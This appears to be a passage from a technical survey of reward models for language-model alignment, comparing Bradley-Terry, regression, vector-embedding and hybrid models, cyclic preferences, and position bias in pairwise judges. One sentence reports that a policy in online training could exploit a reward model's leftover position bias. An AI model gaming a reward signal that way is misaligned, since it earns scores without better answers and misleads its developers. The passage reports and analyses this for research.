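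Ratings might still produce a worse judge, and this was hard to check because public datasets had either ratings or purpose-made preferences. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same prompts and answers. Three to five annotators rated the two answers on a five-point scale and then chose between them, also recording whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. After dropping pairs with too much disagreement or no overall preference, Wang and colleagues had 6,766 pairs for training. They started every model from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tested it on RewardBench:

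| Training method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Pairwise model, label only | 90.0 |
| Strength-weighted Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

Regression and the strength-weighted Bradley-Terry model performed about equally well, differing by only 0.3 points on a test of roughly 3,000 items. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. The pairwise model did worst. They attribute this to its harder task, but caution that a larger or different dataset could change the result.

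The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful) and keep the meaning of the original ratings, so developers can filter training data with a fixed cutoff. Wang and colleagues say that a Bradley-Terry model supports only relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten answers to a prompt.

Ratings are coarser than direct comparisons. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues converted the ratings into preference pairs and continued training the regression model on them, but its score did not improve (92.9). Continuing with the real preferences raised the score to 93.7, so the direct comparisons contained information that the ratings lacked.

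Training a regression model further with the Bradley-Terry loss can change the scale of its scores. The model with scores from −33.5 to 2.7 started as a regression model whose outputs lay between 0 and 4. Wang and colleagues also extrapolated its weights after training, which may have widened the range, but the Bradley-Terry loss does nothing to preserve the original scale. A developer who wants both the extra accuracy and a meaningful cutoff would have to keep some ratings in the later stage of training or recalibrate the scores afterwards.

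### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model used to find good answers only has to put them in the right order. They call this order consistency. A learned score is order-consistent if answers with higher true rewards always get higher learned scores. The learned score is then a strictly increasing function of the true reward. For example, it could be the cube of the true reward, which would distort the gaps between answers but keep the same answer on top.

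They say this is sufficient for optimisation by sampling, which includes best-of-n, and for contextual bandits. A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which a system sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward, and the action does not affect later situations.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model needs more than the order. Dong and colleagues give the ideal policy for that objective, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to

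π₀(a given x) · exp(r(x, a)/η)

where π₀ is the starting model and η sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two possible answers, the starting model gives them equal probability, and η is 1. If their scores differ by 1, the ideal policy picks the better one 73% of the time. If the scores differ by 3, it does so 95% of the time, even though the order is the same. Adding a constant to both scores changes nothing, because the probabilities have to sum to 1 and the constant cancels. So this kind of training depends on the gaps between scores for the same prompt, but not on their zero point.

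If only the ranking of answers matters, the Bradley-Terry loss is optional. Sun and colleagues propose training a classifier on single answers, each labelled by whether it won or lost its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the score. This score still depends on which answers were compared, so it isn't absolute either. An excellent answer that always faced equally excellent ones would win half the time, and the classifier would learn to give it the same score as a poor answer that always faced equally poor ones.

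Sun, Shen and Ton tested the classifiers and Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs and report that the classifiers were effective. The longer version of their paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), explains that they evaluated the models by best-of-n because reinforcement learning would have needed a separate fine-tuning run for each setup. The experiments are therefore a fair test of the use their theory covers, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning.

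Sun and colleagues also suggest asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts. Such answers tend to differ more in quality, which should make the better one easier to identify. These comparisons would link the constants of different prompts, leaving a single constant for the whole model. However, Sun and colleagues used existing reward models as annotators in their experiments. If those models were trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, their rankings of answers to different prompts would depend on the same arbitrary constants. It is also unclear how consistently people could compare answers as different as a recipe and tax advice.

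Order consistency also helps pairwise models. In the example with a triple sum of 0.7, the pairwise model still ranks the answers a, b, c without contradiction, so it can select the best of the three without scores. Failing the triple condition harms this selection only if the preferences form a cycle.

### Scalar models in 2025 and 2026

The leading open scalar models use the simple Bradley-Terry design with much better data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used only the Bradley-Terry loss to train eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million. They report that their best 8-billion-parameter model beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks they tried.

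The version built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3 across the seven tests. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, averaged 70.4. Some judges that write out their reasoning were still competitive on individual tests. One with 32 billion parameters scored 83.9 on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to differences in style, compared with 82.6 for the Qwen3-8B version.

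Liu and colleagues attribute their results to both the amount and the quality of the data. Among earlier 27-billion-parameter models derived from Gemma 2, they found that every variant with a modified loss had a lower average than the original. They also found that gains on RewardBench above a score of about 80 often failed to carry over to newer benchmarks, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences in the HelpSteer2-Preference results.

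Joint comparison also contributed to this success, because the scalar models learned partly from judges that could see both answers. To label many of the pairs, Liu and colleagues showed language models both answers in random order and asked which was better. They say that scoring answers one at a time had worked better elsewhere, but that it was impractical to hold human and AI annotators to a shared standard. They did not include a pairwise classifier like the one Dong and colleagues trained in their comparison, so their results don't show how such a model would do with the same 26 million pairs.

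Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on long answers, lists two Skywork-Reward-V2 models among its top performers. On research reports, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found GPT-4.1 well ahead of a scalar model built on Mistral 7B, but GPT-4.1 is a large commercial model and the scalar model is small and from an earlier generation. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) proposes combining scalar scoring with a judge that writes out its reasoning.

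## The case for embedding each answer as a vector, and whether preferences run in cycles

Scalar scores cannot represent a cycle of preferences. A plain pairwise model can, but it needs a forward pass for every comparison, and its result may depend on the order of the answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the General Preference Model, which avoids all three problems. The network embeds each answer as a vector (a short list of numbers) in a single forward pass, and a fixed formula turns any two vectors into the log-odds that one answer is preferred to the other. Each of the 28 comparisons between eight answers then takes only a few multiplications.

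Vectors are harder to sort and store than scores, so the design is most attractive if real preferences form cycles. The mathematics is straightforward, but the evidence on whether they do is much less clear.

### How two vectors give a preference

The network is a language model with an extra output layer. After the model has processed the prompt and one answer, this layer converts its final internal vector into an even number of values, between two and eight in the experiments. In the simplest case, answer a has the vector (a₁, a₂) and answer b has (b₁, b₂). The log-odds that a beats b are:

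s(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the answers gives:

s(b, a) = b₁a₂ − b₂a₁ = −(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁) = −s(a, b)

Swapping the two answers exactly reverses the sign of the log-odds, whatever values the network outputs. Antisymmetry therefore holds even before training, without running the model in both orders and averaging the results. An answer compared with itself gets log-odds of zero.

If the vectors are longer, the model splits them into pairs of numbers, applies the formula to each pair and adds up the results. In matrix notation, the log-odds are the inner product of Rv_a and v_b, where v_a and v_b are the two vectors and R is a fixed matrix. R has copies of this block along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

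[ 0 −1 ]
[ 1  0 ]

Reflecting R across its diagonal changes the sign of every entry, which is what "skew-symmetric" means. (Zhang and colleagues also print a version of the formula with the opposite sign. The sign used here is the one that makes higher scores win in the Bradley-Terry case below.)

For two vectors of length 1, the formula gives the sine of the angle from a to b, measured anticlockwise. So a beats b if b is less than half a turn anticlockwise from a. Directions go round in a circle, so preferences can too. Take three unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

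- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.866)
- C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The log-odds that A beats B are 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. The angles from B to C and from C to A are also 120 degrees, so the log-odds for those pairs are the same. A therefore beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a probability of about 0.70.

### The scale gate

Zhang and colleagues fix the length of every vector at 1 to keep training stable. With one pair of numbers, this would limit the log-odds to between −1 and 1, and the probabilities to between 0.27 and 0.73. They therefore add a second output layer, the scale gate, which computes a non-negative multiplier for each pair of numbers:

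s(a, b) = λ₁(x)(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁) + λ₂(x)(a₃b₄ − a₄b₃) + …

The multipliers depend only on the prompt x, so they are the same in both orders and don't affect antisymmetry. Training also divides the total by 0.1. With a multiplier of 1, each of the three vectors above would then beat the next with log-odds of 8.66, or a probability of more than 0.999.

The gate lets the model weight the pairs differently for, say, a legal question and a request for a joke. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs can capture qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and style, although the loss does not assign a quality to any pair. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use these scores to train a policy in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, and report that three pairs came to represent roughly distinguishable trade-offs, such as helpfulness against verbosity.

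The gate doesn't always help. With Llama-3.1-8B and eight numbers per answer, removing it lowered the average RewardBench score from 91.90 to 90.59, but with two numbers per answer, removing both the gate and the length restriction raised the average slightly, from 91.37 to 91.50.

### What the vectors can represent

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the second number is always 1. If a has the vector (r(a), 1) and b has (r(b), 1), the log-odds are r(a) × 1 − 1 × r(b) = r(a) − r(b), the difference between the two scores.

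Letting the second number vary gives the model more freedom. No set of scores fits the earlier example with a triple sum of 0.7 (log-odds of 0.8 for a over b, 0.5 for b over c and 0.6 for a over c), but these vectors do:

- a = (1, 0)
- b = (0, 0.8)
- c = (−0.625, 0.6)

For instance, the log-odds of b over c are 0 × 0.6 − 0.8 × (−0.625) = 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors can fit any antisymmetric table of log-odds in this way, and that vectors of 2K numbers are enough for K answers. The construction reserves one pair of numbers in every vector for each answer. In the vector for answer i, the first number in the pair reserved for answer k is 1 if k is i and 0 otherwise. The second number is half the log-odds that k beats i. When the formula compares answers i and j, only the pairs reserved for i and j contribute, and each contributes half of s(i, j).

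The theorem guarantees that suitable vectors exist, but they may have to be long. A hundred answers would need up to 200 numbers each with this construction, or 100 with a more compact one in the same paper. The trained models use at most eight. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a network can work out the right numbers from the text of an answer.

Models that can represent cycles are also harder to fit in one respect. If every item has its own Bradley-Terry score, the log-likelihood of the data is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, so it has no false peaks and a simple optimiser can find the best fit. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no model capable of cycles has a concave log-likelihood.

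If preferences form a cycle, the log-probability that one answer beats another can't be a concave function of the pair of answer vectors. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability above 0.5, and let m be the average of their vectors. The average of the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) is (m, m). If the log-probability were concave, its value at (m, m) would be at least the average of its values at those three pairs, so m would beat itself with a probability above 0.5. This is impossible, because the probability that a vector beats itself is exactly 0.5.

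This probably matters more for small statistical models than for language models, because a language model's loss is not convex in its weights even when it outputs scalar scores.

### The loss of side-by-side reading

The General Preference Model has the same difficulty with small differences as a scalar reward model, because the two answers never attend to each other. It also has to encode any error it detects as a few numbers, because the formula can only combine what the two vectors contain.

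Zhang and colleagues criticise joint pairwise models for their order dependence and for the number of comparisons they need, but their experiments compare the embedding model only with a Bradley-Terry model. They therefore don't measure what is lost by embedding each answer separately instead of reading the two together. A fair test would train the joint, embedding and Bradley-Terry models from the same starting model on the same pairs.

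### Results on RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues trained General Preference Models and Bradley-Terry models on about 80,000 preference pairs. With Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, as the base, the best General Preference Model averaged 82.29 on RewardBench, 7.44 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's 74.85. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 1.34 points, 91.90 to 90.56.

Most of the improvement with Gemma-2B was in chat. Its score rose from 67.3 to 79.6 on ordinary chat and from 63.4 to 75.7 on difficult chat, while safety fell slightly. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best model was a little worse than Bradley-Terry on safety and reasoning.

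A cycle needs at least three answers, and each RewardBench item has only two, so a scalar model could in principle get every item right. The gain must come from something other than modeling cycles, such as the additional output numbers, the fixed vector length or the gate.

The gain was also much smaller when another group repeated the comparison. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, retrained both kinds of model and found gains of 1.23 points with Gemma-2B and 0.68 with Llama-3.1-8B. They tried only vectors of two and four numbers, whereas Zhang and colleagues got their best results with six and eight. But most of the discrepancy with Gemma-2B comes from the higher score of the baseline, the Bradley-Terry model. It scored 74.85 in the original experiments and 79.76 in the new ones, while the General Preference Model with two numbers per answer scored 80.33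 and then 80.99.

One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues divided the scores by 0.1 when training every model, while Zhang and colleagues list this setting only for their own model. On RewardBench 2, a newer and harder test in which the judge chooses among four answers, the retrained models based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.08 for the General Preference Model and 70.10 for Bradley-Terry.

### Results on constructed cycles

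To test cycles directly, Zhang and colleagues built some from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings of several answers to each prompt on instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three answers in which, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. This gave four datasets with 216 to 363 instances each.

After training on these datasets, the General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly in all four. The Bradley-Terry model got 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Any ranking of three answers in a cycle gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong, so no scalar model can exceed 66.7%. This limit is a more useful comparison than the one Zhang and colleagues make with random guessing, which would get 50%. In three of the four datasets, the Bradley-Terry model came within about five points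 of the limit.

The mathematics shows that learning cyclic preferences is possible, and the experiment confirms that a trained network can do it. The experiment is weak evidence that people have such preferences, because no judge in the dataset needed to hold one. The cycle appears because the criterion changes from honesty to helpfulness between comparisons, and the prompt doesn't include the criterion. If it did, a scalar reward model could give each answer one score for honesty and another for helpfulness, and get all three comparisons right.

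Zhang and colleagues also give examples from UltraFeedback in which they find a cycle even though the criterion doesn't change, but a few selected examples can't show how common such cycles are.

### How consistent raters produce a cyclic majority

A group of people can have cyclic preferences even if each of them ranks the answers consistently. In the earlier example, one rater produced a cycle by applying three criteria, which ranked the answers from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Three equal groups of raters produce the same cycle if each group holds one of those rankings. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Makhijani and Ugander build a model on this idea, in which each item has several attributes and wins a comparison by being ahead on most of them.

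This matters for reward models because they usually learn from a pool of raters. But these three rankings produce a cycle only if fewer than half of the raters hold each one. If 60% rank the answers A, B, C and 20% hold each of the other two rankings, then A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.8, and A beats C with probability 0.6, so there is no cycle.

Such cycles are also limited in strength. Each consistent rater agrees with at most two of the three steps in the cycle, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2, and at least one must be two thirds or lower. The loop of vectors 120 degrees apart has a probability of 0.70 at every step, so no pool of consistent raters could produce it when each label comes from one randomly chosen rater.

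Developers who take a majority vote to reduce noise can make this kind of cycle more pronounced in their data. If two thirds of raters prefer one answer to another, the majority of three randomly chosen raters will prefer it with probability 20/27, or about 0.74.

A cycle can even arise when each judgment comes down to a single number. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of Efron's dice:

| Die | Faces |
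|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

Four dice can be numbered so that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability two thirds. The higher roll always wins, but the cycle is possible because each die's rolls are distributed differently. Preferences between answers could also run in cycles if one answer gets the same reaction from everybody while another delights a few readers and disappoints the rest. The Bradley-Terry model rules out such cycles by assuming that the noise has the same distribution for every answer.

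### Telling cycles from noise

Researchers disagree about how often people's preferences cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, cite studies of human choice from 1969 to 2021 that report intransitive preferences, and others that question how common they are. The work on vector embeddings does not establish how often preferences between language-model answers cycle, since Huang and colleagues also constructed their cycles from UltraFeedback ratings.

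Counting cycles in ordinary preference data would overstate how often preferences are truly cyclic, because noise alone can produce cycles. Suppose a judge truly prefers A to B to C but makes an independent error on each comparison with probability e. A cycle appears if the judge gets only the comparison between A and C wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)². A cycle in the opposite direction appears if the judge gets only that comparison right, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total simplifies to e(1 − e), so with an error rate of 10%, 9% of such triples would look cyclic. A judge that flipped a coin for every comparison would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

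A true cycle requires all three preference probabilities to be above 0.5, so researchers have to estimate each one from repeated judgments. If the true probabilities are all 0.6, 100 independent judgments per pair, or 300 for one triple, give each estimate a standard error of about 0.05. Each expected estimate is then only two standard errors above 0.5. Preference datasets with a single label per pair don't contain these repeated judgments.

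AI judges can easily repeat a comparison, but position bias can create false cycles. If a judge always picks the first answer, and the researcher presents the pairs as (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, however many times the comparisons are repeated in that order. Researchers need to average over both orders before they count cycles. Any cycle that remains may still be specific to that judge and not shared by human raters.

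### A cyclic part without a cycle

Preferences can depart from a scoring model without forming a cycle. Singh and Davidov show that any antisymmetric set of preferences splits in exactly one way into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part, with the two parts at right angles to each other. For three answers, the cyclic part is the triple sum divided by three. Applied to the example with a triple sum of 0.7, the split is:

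| | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Part that scores can represent | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Cyclic part | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.23 |

The cyclic part raises c's chance of beating a, but a is still preferred. To create a cycle, the cyclic part would have to exceed 0.83, the score gap between the best and worst of the three answers. The same cyclic part could create a cycle if the scores were closer together, so cycles are most likely among answers of nearly equal quality. A scalar reward model can therefore get many probabilities somewhat wrong and still rank most answers correctly.

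### Can one answer beat a whole cycle?

Most people would expect some answers to be better than others even if preferences sometimes run in cycles. For instance, readers might prefer the style of letter A to B, B to C, and C to A, finding all three acceptable but a fourth letter clearly better. Huang and colleagues argue that the General Preference Model can't reliably represent both the cycle and the fourth letter's superiority.

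With two numbers per answer, they are right. The vectors for A, B and C in the 120-degree example add up to (0, 0). For any fourth answer D, the formula is linear in the second vector, so

s(D, A) + s(D, B) + s(D, C) = s(D, A + B + C) = 0

and D can't have positive log-odds against all three. Huang and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for every cycle when the vectors have only two numbers. To form a cycle, the vectors must surround the origin, but D can only beat vectors that lie within half a turn of its own.

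Four numbers per answer are enough to fix the example. If we append (1, 0) to the vectors for A, B and C and set D to (0, 0, 0, −1), D beats each of them with log-odds of 1, and the cycle among A, B and C is unchanged.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* goes further, claiming as a theorem that for any fixed vector length, there is a cycle for which no vector can represent an answer D that beats every member. The proof uses a cycle whose vectors repeat the same two numbers in every pair. No D can beat all of its members, but only because the proof keeps those vectors fixed. A single pair of larger numbers could produce the same log-odds within the cycle, leaving the other pairs free to represent D's wins. A cycle with a more complicated pattern of log-odds could still need every pair, so the concern is reasonable, but this example doesn't demonstrate it.

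### Adding a scalar score to the vectors

Huang and colleagues propose a hybrid that gives each answer both a score and a vector:

s(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) + cyclic term

The hybrid's cyclic term is the General Preference Model's formula. Suppose A, B and C all score 0 and have unit vectors 120 degrees apart, while D scores 2. The cyclic term stays between −1 and 1, so it can reduce D's 2-point lead by at most 1. D therefore beats each of the others with log-odds of at least 1, or a probability of at least 0.73. The hybrid is antisymmetric and needs one forward pass per answer.

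The Blade-Chest model of 2016, which predicts the winners of matches between players, is a precedent for the hybrid. According to Makhijani and Ugander, it adds a difference between two scores to a cyclic term, and improves only modestly on Bradley-Terry unless the vectors are long. The hybrid is a special case of the General Preference Model, with one pair of numbers fixed to the form (score, 1). A General Preference Model with two more numbers could represent anything the hybrid can, but the hybrid may learn ordinary rankings more easily because that pair is reserved for them from the start.

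Huang and colleagues tested this on constructed sets of four answers, with one dominant answer and a cycle among the other three. The models first learned to pick the dominant answer, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to about 75%. All but a General Preference Model with two numbers then learned the cycle. The hybrid completed the first stage faster than a General Preference Model with four numbers and reached a higher final accuracy.

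On the standard benchmarks, the differences were small. These are the averages for the best version of each model that Huang and colleagues trained:

| Test and starting model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
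| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The hybrid came first in every row, which is encouraging, but the evidence for some of the finer claims is weak. Huang and colleagues emphasise its results on the part of RewardBench 2 that includes several equally good answers, where the hybrid scored 74.51% with Llama-3.1-8B and the other two models 73.53%. All the reported scores for this part are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that the set has 102 items and the hybrid led by one. Removing parts of the hybrid also had inconsistent effects. In the larger version, based on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the restriction on vector length raised the average from 70.67 to 71.25, and removing the gate raised it to 71.04.

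The trained hybrid mixes rankings and cycles more than the formula suggests. The cyclic term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in one model based on Gemma-2B. Against an average opponent, an answer with the vector (a₁, a₂) therefore gets −0.51a₁ − 0.13a₂ from the cyclic term, before any scaling. This works like a second score, so ranking answers by r alone would leave out part of what the model had learned about their overall quality.

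## Why the order of the answers changes the verdict, and how antisymmetry is enforced

A vector embedding is antisymmetric because a fixed formula compares the two answers. A joint pairwise model instead computes its verdict from a single text containing both answers, and its network treats the first and second positions differently.

One reason is position encoding. A transformer needs information about where each token stands, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. If the two answers swap places, their tokens get new positions, which slightly changes all the later calculations.

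Order also matters because models such as Llama use causal attention, which limits each token to information from earlier tokens. Suppose answer a has an error in its fourth line that answer b avoids. Answer b can affect the vectors of that line only if a comes second. Zhang and colleagues attribute the order dependence of joint models to causal attention and position encoding. An encoder such as PairRanker's has no causal attention, but it still encodes positions.

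Another, smaller problem with the label-token design is that a language model may favor the token "A" over "B" whatever the answers contain, and "A" always refers to the first answer. If the logit for "A" is 0.5 too high on every input, the first answer gets an extra 0.5 in log-odds.

### What random order does during training

If a developer always puts the chosen answer first, a network can reach a loss of zero by outputting a probability of 1 for every input, without using the answers at all. Tang and colleagues therefore train their pairwise models on both orders. Write P(a, b) for the model's probability that a wins when a comes first, w for the chosen answer and l for the rejected one. Their loss for one record is:

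loss = −½ log P(w, l) − ½ log(1 − P(l, w))

A network that ignores the answers now does best by always outputting 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69, so a network must use the answers to get a lower loss. With unlimited data and capacity, the loss is lowest when the output equals the true preference probability in both orders, which makes the output antisymmetric.

A finite network is not guaranteed to be antisymmetric. The loss treats the two slots alike, but the network computes each order differently and makes different errors in each. Many developers also pick one random order per record and train for a single epoch, so training never includes the same pair in both orders.

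Shuffling the answers corrects order bias on average, but not necessarily on each pair. If the network can shift all its log-odds by a constant, the derivative of the loss with respect to that constant is zero at the lowest loss. This happens only if the average probability for the first answer equals the share of training records in which the first answer won, and shuffling makes that share one half. A model could still favor the first slot for long answers and the second slot for short ones, because these biases can cancel out in the average.

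Zhang and colleagues say that the output of joint models is "still highly asymmetric" after shuffling, though they give no figure. Tang and colleagues also found that they could not fully remove the bias, and that a policy in online training could easily exploit what was left. They don't describe how, but one possibility is that if the policy's answers always go in the first slot, training will favor any style of writing that benefits most from being there.

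### Separating the preference from the position bias

Let f(a, b) be the log-odds that a wins when a comes first, and f(b, a) the log-odds that b wins when b comes first. Any such function splits into two parts:

s(a, b) = ½ (f(a, b) − f(b, a))

β(a, b) = ½ (f(a, b) + f(b, a))

The two parts, s and β, add up to f(a, b). Swapping the answers changes the sign of s, so s is antisymmetric, and it is the model's preference between the two answers. The other part, β, stays the same when the answers swap. It is the position bias, the advantage that the model gives to the first slot on this pair. If β is negative, the second slot has the advantage.

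Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first, and gives B a probability of 0.45 when B comes first. Antisymmetry would require 0.20 in the second case. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.20, so:

- s = ½ (1.39 + 0.20) = 0.79
- β = ½ (1.39 − 0.20) = 0.59

The model scores A 0.79 higher than B in log-odds and adds 0.59 to whichever answer comes first. Without this order bias, the probability that A wins is about 0.69.

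A developer can also average the probabilities instead of the log-odds. A wins with probability 0.80 in one order and 0.55 in the other, which averages to 0.675. The two methods give slightly different confidences but always pick the same winner. The average probability is above 0.5 exactly when A's probability in one order is greater than one minus its probability in the other, which is also when the two log-odds have a positive sum. Tang and colleagues take the sign of P(a, b) − P(b, a), which picks the same winner too.

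In the example, A wins in both orders because the preference s is stronger than the bias β. The verdict changes with the order only when |β| > |s|. With the same bias of 0.59 but a preference of only 0.3, whichever answer came first would have won. Such reversals are therefore most likely between answers of similar quality, which are also the pairs that joint comparison is supposed to help with.

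### How large the bias is in current judges

Researchers measure position bias in several ways, and their numbers are not interchangeable. Suppose each test pair has a better answer and a worse one, and the judge must choose between them in both orders. It can pick the better answer twice, the worse answer twice, the first slot twice or the second slot twice. In the last two cases, its two verdicts contradict each other.

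Many papers report a judge's accuracy with the better answer first and its accuracy with the better answer second. The gap between the two equals the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot in both orders, minus the share on which it picks the second slot in both orders. A gap of 15 points means that the judge contradicts itself on at least 15% of pairs. But a gap of zero doesn't rule out contradictions. A judge that picked the first slot in both orders on 20% of pairs, and the second slot in both orders on another 20%, would have no gap but would contradict itself on 40% of pairs.

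*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, measures position bias by subtracting accuracy in the reversed order from accuracy in the benchmark's original order. This works only if the better image is usually in the same position in the original benchmark. If the better image comes first half the time, a judge that always picks the first image gets 50% in both orders and appears unbiased.

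These are some recent results for judges of text:

| Judge | Test | Accuracy in one order | Accuracy in the other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | Instruction-following (PPE-IFEval) | 75.8 | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| RM-R1-7B, Qwen version | Instruction-following (InfoBench) | 81.8 | 69.9 | 11.9 |
| RM-R1-7B, DeepSeek version | Instruction-following (InfoBench) | 78.3 | 68.4 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Formal proofs | 85.0 | 69.7 | 15.3 |
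| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Formal proofs | 94.9 | 9.8 | 85.1 |

The first three rows show trained reward models that compare two answers, and the results come from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). RRM-7B averages 52.7% accuracy over the two orders, barely better than guessing. A developer who tested it only in the favorable order would have thought it was right three quarters of the time.

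The last two rows show language models prompted to choose between a correct and an incorrect proof in *FormalRewardBench* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 does better when the correct proof comes first, but still scores well above chance when it comes second. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write proofs, picks the first proof almost regardless of which one is correct.

The favored slot varies between models. GPT-4o leaned towards the second proof on the same test. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which tests judges of speech recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni favored the first recording on all five criteria. SpeechJudge, a model fine-tuned to judge how natural speech sounds, favored the second and had the largest bias of the models tested, with an average gap of 29.4 points.

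The direction of the bias can even change for a single judge. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare solutions to maths competition problems. It picked the first solution 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written the solutions, and 68% of the time when Qwen3-8B had. Because β depends on the answers, a developer can't measure a judge's bias once and subtract the same amount from every verdict.

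*AesRM* (2026), a paper on judging the look of generated videos, tested an earlier pairwise reward model, UniRM, on two benchmarks with each pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed the preferred video on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in the other. The contradiction rate depends on the pairs in the test, so a single rate doesn't describe a judge.

### Why removing the bias can't increase the squared error

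We can naturally assume that the true log-odds t(a, b) are antisymmetric, because the probability that a person prefers a to b shouldn't depend on which answer comes first in the input. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* that the best possible predictor is antisymmetric whenever swapping the two items and changing the sign of the prediction leaves the loss unchanged.

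Swapping the inputs of the best predictor f and changing the sign of its output gives a second predictor, which outputs −f(b, a) for the pair (a, b). If both orders are equally likely, the two predictors have the same average loss. If there is only one best predictor, they must be identical, so f(a, b) = −f(b, a).

Now compare a biased model with the true log-odds. For the order (a, b), the model outputs s + β and the target is t. For (b, a), it outputs −s + β and the target is −t. If both orders are equally likely, the average squared error is:

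½ (s + β − t)² + ½ (−s + β + t)² = (s − t)² + β²

The cross terms cancel because they have opposite signs. Replacing f with s leaves only (s − t)², so the error falls by exactly β², which is zero only if there was no bias on that pair.

In the example above, suppose the true log-odds are 1.0. The squared errors are 0.15 with A first and 0.64 with B first, an average of 0.39. Without the bias, the error is 0.04 in both orders.

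The same argument applies to the squared error of the probabilities, if the developer averages those instead, and to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the log-odds, so the loss at the average of two log-odds is never more than the average of their losses.

The guarantee holds for the average over both orders, not for each verdict. If the true log-odds had been 1.4, for example, the model would have been almost exactly right with A first, and removing the bias would have made that output worse.

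The correction does not guarantee better accuracy. Suppose A is slightly better, and the model outputs log-odds of 0.1 for A when A comes first and 0.5 for B when B comes first. Before the correction, the model is right in one of the two orders. Afterwards, s is −0.2, so it picks B in both. Individual pairs can get worse in this way even if the correction improves accuracy overall.

Human raters can also have a position bias, such as favoring the answer on the left of the screen. If the labeling interface randomizes the sides, this bias averages out over many labels. If it doesn't, and one language model's answers always appear on the left, the labels will be biased toward that model, and removing the network's position bias won't correct them.

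### What goes wrong without antisymmetry

The most obvious problem with order dependence is that a system can store two contradictory verdicts on the same pair. If it uses both as training data, one trains the policy to write more like a and the other to write more like b.

The model can also give one answer a higher chance of winning when both slots contain the same text. In that case, s(a, a) is zero and f(a, a) = β(a, a), so a bias of 0.59 would give the first copy a 64% chance of winning. A developer can therefore measure the bias on identical copies without any labels. Identical answers are unusual inputs, though, so the bias on real pairs may differ.

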